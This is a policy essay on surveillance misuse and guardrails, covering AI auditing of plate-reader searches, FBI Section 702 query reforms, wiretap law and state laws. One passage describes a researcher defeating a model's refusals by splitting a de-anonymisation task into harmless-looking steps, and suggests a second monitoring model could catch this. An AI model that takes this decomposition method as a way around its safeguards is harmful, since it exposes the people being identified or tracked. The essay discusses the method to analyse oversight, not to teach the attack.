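A language model could compare every one of those searches with the case file. If each comparison takes 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, checking all 230,000 would cost about $58 with GPT-6 Luna or $1,150 with GPT-6.1 Sol at list prices. Auditors would no longer have to rely on samples, or on patterns as obvious as an officer searching the same plate 60 times in a day. A model could flag a single search for someone who shares an address with the officer's former wife.

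Many of the model's warnings would be false, for the same reason that most plate alerts can be. If one search in 200 were improper, and the model caught 90 percent of those but also flagged 1 percent of the proper ones, it would produce about 3,300 warnings over two years of searches, nearly 70 percent of them mistaken. But each false warning would take a reviewer perhaps ten minutes to check against a case file, and it would not lead police to stop anyone at gunpoint. Checking all the warnings would take about 550 hours. Misuse detection is therefore one of the better uses for an imperfect model, provided that a person looks at the evidence before accusing an officer.

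AI could also reduce how much officers see. A detective who wants to know whether one car was near three robberies has to look through all of its sightings. A model could return only a yes or no, so the detective would not see the driver's trips to a clinic or a mosque. This use is the strongest example for Richard Posner's defense of automated sifting, but Daniel Solove's objection still applies, because the agency would keep the whole file and could change the settings later.

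A model might also enforce purpose limits. Flock's software once accepted "hehehe" as a reason for a search, which a language model would reject. A model could require the officer to cite a case, check the case report, and block the search if the plate was unrelated. When "abortion" was entered in the reason for the Johnson County, Texas, search, a model could have flagged the conflict with Illinois law and sent the request to a supervisor before the search ran.

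The field evidence mostly concerns the first of these uses and comes from the Georgia agencies that used Flock's audit tool to catch employee misuse. The case for hidden results and automatic refusals is based mainly on what the technology should be able to do.

Before Lermen and colleagues ran their experiment on the scientists' interviews, Li had identified six of 24 scientists in the same dataset. Li got around the model's refusals by breaking the job into steps that each looked harmless. A dishonest officer could do something similar. The system might refuse to find his ex-girlfriend but still list blue Hondas near a certain gym on Tuesday evenings. A second model that read his questions together might catch this, if the agency had installed one.

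Agencies have much more reason to use AI on the public than on themselves, because they get credit for solving cases, while discovered misuse leads to lawsuits and bad press. Most of Flock's police customers left its audit tool off while it was optional. The favorable case, in which AI helps catch misuse, therefore depends on someone outside the agency requiring the checks and seeing the results.

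### Fewer people who can refuse

Large-scale surveillance used to need many people, and some of them objected. In September 1972, President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the Army's files on civilians. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress later restricted and then ended the program.

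If a model does most of the reading, fewer people need to know the purpose of the search. Suppose each person in a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing in a way that matters or of telling the public. The chance that at least one person does so rises quickly with the number of people in the program.

*chance that at least one person does = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of people*

The chance is about 78 percent with 1,500 people, the number of agents in the Army's program, and 2 percent with 20. The true odds are unknown, and the decisions of people in one office are not independent, since a frightened or loyal staff may all stay silent. Still, it is clear enough that the chance falls when fewer people are involved. Hiring dropped at Chinese police agencies that bought face-recognition software, which is slight evidence that staffing does change.

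The conscience of staff has been a weak protection against surveillance abuses in the past. COINTELPRO and the CIA's mail opening each lasted 15 years or more, even though many staff members knew about them. Because this safeguard seldom worked, losing it matters less than it first appears.

Automation may bring in new people who can object, such as the engineers who maintain the system and the company that supplies the model. Models can also refuse requests, as Claude sometimes did with government users. But an agency can replace a model more easily than 1,500 agents, and the next model may not refuse. A computer system can also keep better records than office staff can. If officials leave logging on, a single leaker might be able to show the public every question they asked the system, which would be better evidence than Pyle had.

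Coworkers are an informal check on smaller abuses. In Orange City, Florida, a colleague could warn an officer about his search only because it was visible on the officer's screen. An officer who asks an AI agent to watch for a car and text him when it moves doesn't need to have anything on his screen that a coworker might notice.

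## Whether legal guardrails reduce abuse

The lack of legal guardrails would matter little unless strict rules reduce officials' misuse of surveillance tools. This is hard to test because places with strict rules often look harder for violations and so find more of them. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which the rules changed and someone counted instances of misuse before and after.

### FBI searches of Americans' messages

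The FBI's use of Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law, is the most detailed of these cases. Under this law, the government orders American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to ODNI's annual statistical report, *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side, reviews the program's general procedures once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets.

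An American's messages to a target may end up in the data. An FBI agent can search the data for that American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. This is called a U.S. person query. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department reviewers found few violations in the program's early years but many more from about 2016. FBI staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to a surveillance court opinion released in 2023, the analyst who ran the donor search thought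 foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but government lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence.

The people searched came from both left and right, so the searches were more likely careless than planned to hurt one side, though even a careless search exposes a donor's messages to the government.

The FBI's standard already forbade these searches, so the case is mainly a test of enforcement, and several weak attempts at enforcement failed. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It noted that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center required staff to write down their reason for searching for an American, but the FBI did not. The FBI then began asking for a reason, but agents could choose one from a menu after running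 the search. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

From 2018, Congress also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The software still let agents read the results without one. By September 2021, the FBI had never asked for an order, although the Justice Department had reported multiple violations of the requirement.

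The changes that followed were harder to ignore.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June–August 2021 | Searches skip Section 702 data unless the agent chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches |
| Fall 2021 | Agents must write out their facts instead of picking a reason from a menu |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
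| June 2023 | Repeated negligence can cost an agent access to the data |
| September 2023 | Agents must give the reason before searching, and lawyers must approve every batch |
| April 2024 | Congress requires approval of nearly every search for an American and an audit of each one, and bans most searches made only for evidence of a crime |

In 2021, about 9.4 percent of the queries that department lawyers reviewed did not meet the standard. The share dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022 and to less than 1 percent in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year, the lawyers checked all 9,089 queries that agents had labeled as searches for Americans and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Sixty-eight of the 127 did not meet the standard itself. Agents had mistyped the search term in 37 of these and forgotten to narrow the search in 13. In the other 18, about one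 in 500 of the queries checked, they didn't have enough facts to justify searching.

These results are good, but the inspector general's staff relied on the department lawyers' decisions and did not examine the queries. An agent can also comply with the standard without having probable cause to suspect the American of anything, so critics may still consider a compliant search abusive.

The clearest improvement was in batch jobs, which let an agent run many search terms at once with a single justification. From 2019 through 2021, these produced tens of thousands of improper queries. Lawyers have approved every batch since September 2023, and in that time reviewers have found two that failed the standard. Agents also ran fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to five in the spring of 2025, but that tenfold drop is too small to explain the improvement.

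### What the falling numbers mean

Government officials cite the total number of searches as further evidence of reform. The FBI counts from December to November.

| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The total for 2021 was unusually high because about 1.9 million of that year's queries came from an effort to find possible victims of foreign hackers. The FBI also overcounts, because if one term in a batch of 50 refers to an American, it records all 50 as U.S. person queries.

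Most of the drop in 2022 probably came from the new default setting. Agents had been searching Section 702 data without meaning to, because the system included it unless they opted out. The surveillance court saw no other apparent explanation for the sudden decline. The new setting protected people because an accidental search can bring up someone's email just as a deliberate one can, though critics can fairly say that it was a software fix and not a change in attitude at the FBI.

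Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* attributes some of the fall to a change in how the FBI counts queries. The bureau first reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021, counting repeated searches separately, and later switched to counting each search term once. The table uses the newer method throughout, so it does not compare the 3.4 million with later figures counted differently. Under the old method, the drop is nearly the same, from 3.4 million to about 200,000 in a year.

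A more serious problem is that some searches were never counted. The FBI's main system had an "advanced filter" that let an agent looking at a foreign target's messages pick a name from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's communications. Picking an American's name was in effect a U.S. person query, but the FBI did not treat it as one, so agents probably ran these searches without a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and auditors did not see them. Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, and the FBI turned it off in early 2025.

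Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that the 2024 reforms had "a dramatic effect" (*The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*, 2026). He acknowledged that data on the filter searches is missing, but said most of them would probably have complied because agents were looking within results they had already been allowed to see. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thinks the filter searches plainly met the legal definition of a query. Just Security concludes that the compliance rate and the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown.

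Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year after the 2024 law. If the filter left two or three searches a month per employee uncounted, the missing searches would total about 52,000, enough to cancel out the drop from 57,094 to 5,518. That is quite possible. Canceling out the drop since 2021 would take more than 1,000 uncounted searches per employee in a year, which is much harder to believe. The filter may also have been in use before 2024, in which case the earlier totals are too low as well.

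The long decline is therefore almost certainly real, but the further drop in 2024 is in doubt. About 98 percent of the total fall came before December 2023, months before Congress passed its reforms, so most of the credit belongs to department officials who ordered changes and to a court that kept telling them the earlier changes weren't enough. Congress then made many of those changes harder for a later FBI director to undo.

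Stricter rules may also discourage useful searches. Several FBI and Justice Department employees told the inspector general that agents might now be skipping searches they should run, and missing threats as a result. Some blamed the paperwork and the fear of discipline. The inspector general did not investigate why searches had fallen, so nobody knows how many useful ones agents have given up. At least one field office requires a written reason and a lawyer's approval even for searches about foreigners. Staff there said the requirement had not been an unreasonable burden, and that agents liked having a record to protect them.

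Just Security argues that the lower number of searches makes a warrant rule more practical. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that 28 percent of the 2025 searches returned any Section 702 information. Most warrant proposals would let an agent check for a result before going to court, so at most about 2,100 of them would have needed court approval. That is more than seven times the 278 orders that the surveillance court issued for individual targets in 2025. The court would need more judges or staff, but the task no longer looks impossible, as it did when there were three million searches a year. Intelligence agencies still object that waiting for a judge would slow urgent investigations. A warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212–212 vote in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

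The law behind all these rules lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance continues under a one-year approval that the court reportedly gave in March. The court keeps its oversight role during that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court also reportedly ruled that using a filter to find an American's messages counts as a query, a decision the administration planned to appeal.

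Congress had not restored the law by the latest reports. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by senior Democrats on the intelligence committees to renew it before their party takes control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the existing approval expires on March 17, 2027, and the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

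Some of the safeguards may have weakened. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was to end by April 20, 2026, though the department may choose to keep auditing. Critics say the FBI disbanded its own audit office in 2025, but the inspector general reported that October that a plan to move the office into another division was still awaiting the department's approval. The inspector general also warned that a single good year did not prove that the FBI's problems were over.

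### Wiretaps since 1968

The federal wiretap statute has a much longer record. An earlier law, from 1934, made it a crime to intercept and disclose a phone call. The Justice Department read this as permission to tap phones as long as nobody outside the government learned what agents had heard. In *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia district attorney, described how police in several cities routinely tapped phones, sometimes in states that prohibited it.

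Congress replaced this arrangement in 1968 with Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. A senior prosecutor must approve each application. A judge must then find probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime, and must also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, though a judge can extend it, and officers must try not to record irrelevant calls. The target normally learns of the wiretap afterward. Anyone who taps a phone illegally faces up to five years in prison and a lawsuit from the victim, and prosecutors can't use the recordings in court. Judges and prosecutors report every order, and the federal courts publish an annual count.

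Judges approved about 300 wiretaps in 1969, 4,148 in 2015 and 2,245 in 2021. The police in Norfolk, Virginia, alone ran about 115,000 license plate searches a year, about 50 times the national number of wiretaps in 2021. A plate search reveals far less than a phone call. It also costs almost nothing, while the average wiretap cost about $42,000 in 2015, so the law is not the only reason wiretaps are rare.

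Nobody can count illegal wiretaps, but some cases suggest how well the 1968 federal wiretap law works. Police in New Haven, Connecticut, tapped phones illegally from 1964 to 1971, continuing for three years after Congress passed the law. A newspaper exposed them in 1977, and more than 1,000 people later shared a $1.75 million settlement. The penalties evidently did not deter the police at first, but the victims had a law under which to sue, which most people tracked through a license plate reader do not.

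Tara Lenich, a Brooklyn prosecutor, had to forge a judge's signature to wiretap a police detective and a colleague, and she had to forge it again whenever an order was about to expire. Her office didn't find out for more than a year, and she went to prison for a year. Her case shows that a determined insider can get around a warrant requirement. But Zachary Klein, the Texas officer who misused plate readers 25,000 times, never had to forge anything. Many people who would look up a former partner's plate would probably not forge a court order.

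Requiring a judge's approval also protects people only if the judge reviews applications carefully. In 2014 a single state judge in Riverside County, California, approved more than 600 wiretaps, about one in six of the national total. USA Today and The Desert Sun reported that federal drug agents were taking cases there even though Justice Department lawyers doubted the wiretaps would survive in federal court. The district attorney had also let his deputies approve applications, although the statute required him to do so himself. After a new district attorney tightened the process, the number of wiretaps fell sharply. The annual count helped because anyone could see that one suburban county was tapping far more phones than Los Angeles or New York.

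The guardrail was least effective against the White House. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Nobody went to prison. In 2008 Congress shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the program, in the same act that created Section 702. Criminal penalties deter police officers and county prosecutors much more than they deter officials who expect the president to defend them.

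### Laws that agencies got around

Police have also broken newer laws on plate readers and face recognition. The California attorney general reads a state law in effect since 2016 as barring police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In June 2025 the news organization CalMatters reported that police and sheriffs in Southern California had broken this ban more than 100 times in one month by searching plate data for federal agents. The searches appeared in a log that the group Oakland Privacy had obtained from the Riverside County sheriff. The Los Angeles police and the San Diego and Orange County sheriffs were among the departments that ran them.

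Some of these searches may have concerned drug smuggling or other serious crimes that most Californians would want police to pursue. The law has no exception for such crimes, but officers who work with federal agents every day may not have thought of a quick favor as data sharing. Blocking federal users in the software could not have stopped these searches, because a local officer ran each one and passed on the result.

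For most of a decade, police chiefs had little reason to fear the ban. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500, but this is hard to do because nobody has to tell drivers that an officer has shared their data. The state was also slow to enforce the law. In 2020 its auditor examined four agencies and found that the Los Angeles police had no plate-reader policy and that the other three had incomplete ones. The attorney general first sued a city over illegal sharing in October 2025, when he took El Cajon to court.

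San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them, none of which produced a match. The police department said it had not authorized the requests. The public learned of them partly because the department had to report to the city's elected supervisors.

Five violations are embarrassing, but they don't show that the ban failed. In New York City, which has no such ban and about ten times as many people, police officers requested 9,850 face searches in 2019. At that rate, San Francisco's police would have made nearly 1,000 requests a year. Even if they broke the ban 50 times rather than five, it would still have prevented almost all the expected searches. The comparison is rough, since San Francisco used the technology little before the ban, but it is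 a better measure of the law than the number of violations alone.

The evasion in New Orleans was more serious. In 2022 the city council allowed police to use face recognition, but only to identify suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report how they used it. But from early 2023, Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, scanned faces on the street with more than 200 cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones when it spotted someone on a wanted list. The Post linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, many of which police did not disclose in their reports to the council. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Post published its story.

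Supporters say the cameras caught dangerous people, and some of the arrests probably made the city safer. If so, the police had a good case to put to the council, which had already relaxed the rules once. By relying on a private network, they avoided both the vote and the reporting duty. The ordinance was written for searches run by the police, and it was a poor fit for a private group that ran the searches and gave officers the results.

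### Comparing states

In principle, comparing states should show whether plate-reader laws reduce misuse. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff accused of searching for his wife's car could not be prosecuted for it because the state has no crime of plate-reader misuse. Georgia does, so when Michael Steffman, the police chief in Braselton, was caught searching for Marci Bakely's car, state agents could charge him with misusing plate readers as well as stalking.

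A specific offense matters most when the victim doesn't know about the searches or isn't afraid, because stalking may then be hard to prove. With a specific offense, a prosecutor can rely on the log. Such a law may also deter some officers, but the available numbers aren't enough to establish that. Georgia has a specific law yet far more known incidents per resident than the rest of the country, most likely because its agencies looked harder. Similarly, California's duty to report violations involving police databases produces large totals that other states don't have.

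New Hampshire's law avoids this problem by requiring police to delete the record of a plate within three minutes unless it matches a wanted list. That leaves almost no old sightings to search, whether for an improper purpose or a real investigation, though an officer could still abuse the list itself.

Virginia may provide a better test. Its plate-reader law, which took effect in July 2025, lists permitted purposes, limits storage to 21 days and makes misuse a crime. Researchers could compare search logs from before and after that date, counting, for example, how often one officer searched for the same plate late at night. This count would not depend on who got caught. If they did the same in a neighboring state whose law had not changed, they could separate the law's effect from that of Flock's new audit tool, which reached both states at about the same time. No one has published such a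 study, so for now the state comparison supports no firm conclusion.

### The features that seem to matter

Approval seems to matter most when a search can't run without it. The FBI ignored a requirement to get court orders as long as its software let agents skip that step, but improper batch searches nearly disappeared once batches needed a lawyer's approval. Those lawyers worked for the FBI, so even internal approval can prevent careless searches. Internal approval offers less protection when an agency's leaders want the search. The deputy director who approves queries about politicians owes his job to the administration, and the FBI keeps no record of the requests he turns down. For searches like these, an outside judge is worth the delay if someone also publishes how many requests each judge approves.

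Logging helps only if it covers every way of reaching the data. The FBI left searches made with its filter out of its official count, apparently because it misread the law. New Orleans left out searches made through private cameras, with much less excuse. A better logging rule would apply whenever an officer receives the information, regardless of which tool found it or who owns the tool.

The evidence on penalties is mixed. The threat of prison did not stop New Haven's police, and Georgia's criminal law did not stop Steffman. But even penalties that fail to deter remove the offender and give the victim a legal case. Smaller, more certain penalties may deter better. The FBI can suspend an agent's access in days rather than years while it investigates an improper search, but the bureau made so many changes at once that nobody can isolate this rule's effect.

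There is less evidence for notice than for the other guardrails, mainly because governments have rarely tried it outside wiretaps and physical searches. The 2024 law requires the FBI to tell members of Congress when it searches for them, with an exception for ongoing investigations. The FBI said it sent no notices in the first year. Ordinary Americans have no such right. For license plates, the closest equivalent has been an unofficial website, Have I Been Flocked, where Bakely and the two people in the Milwaukee case found searches that their police departments had missed.
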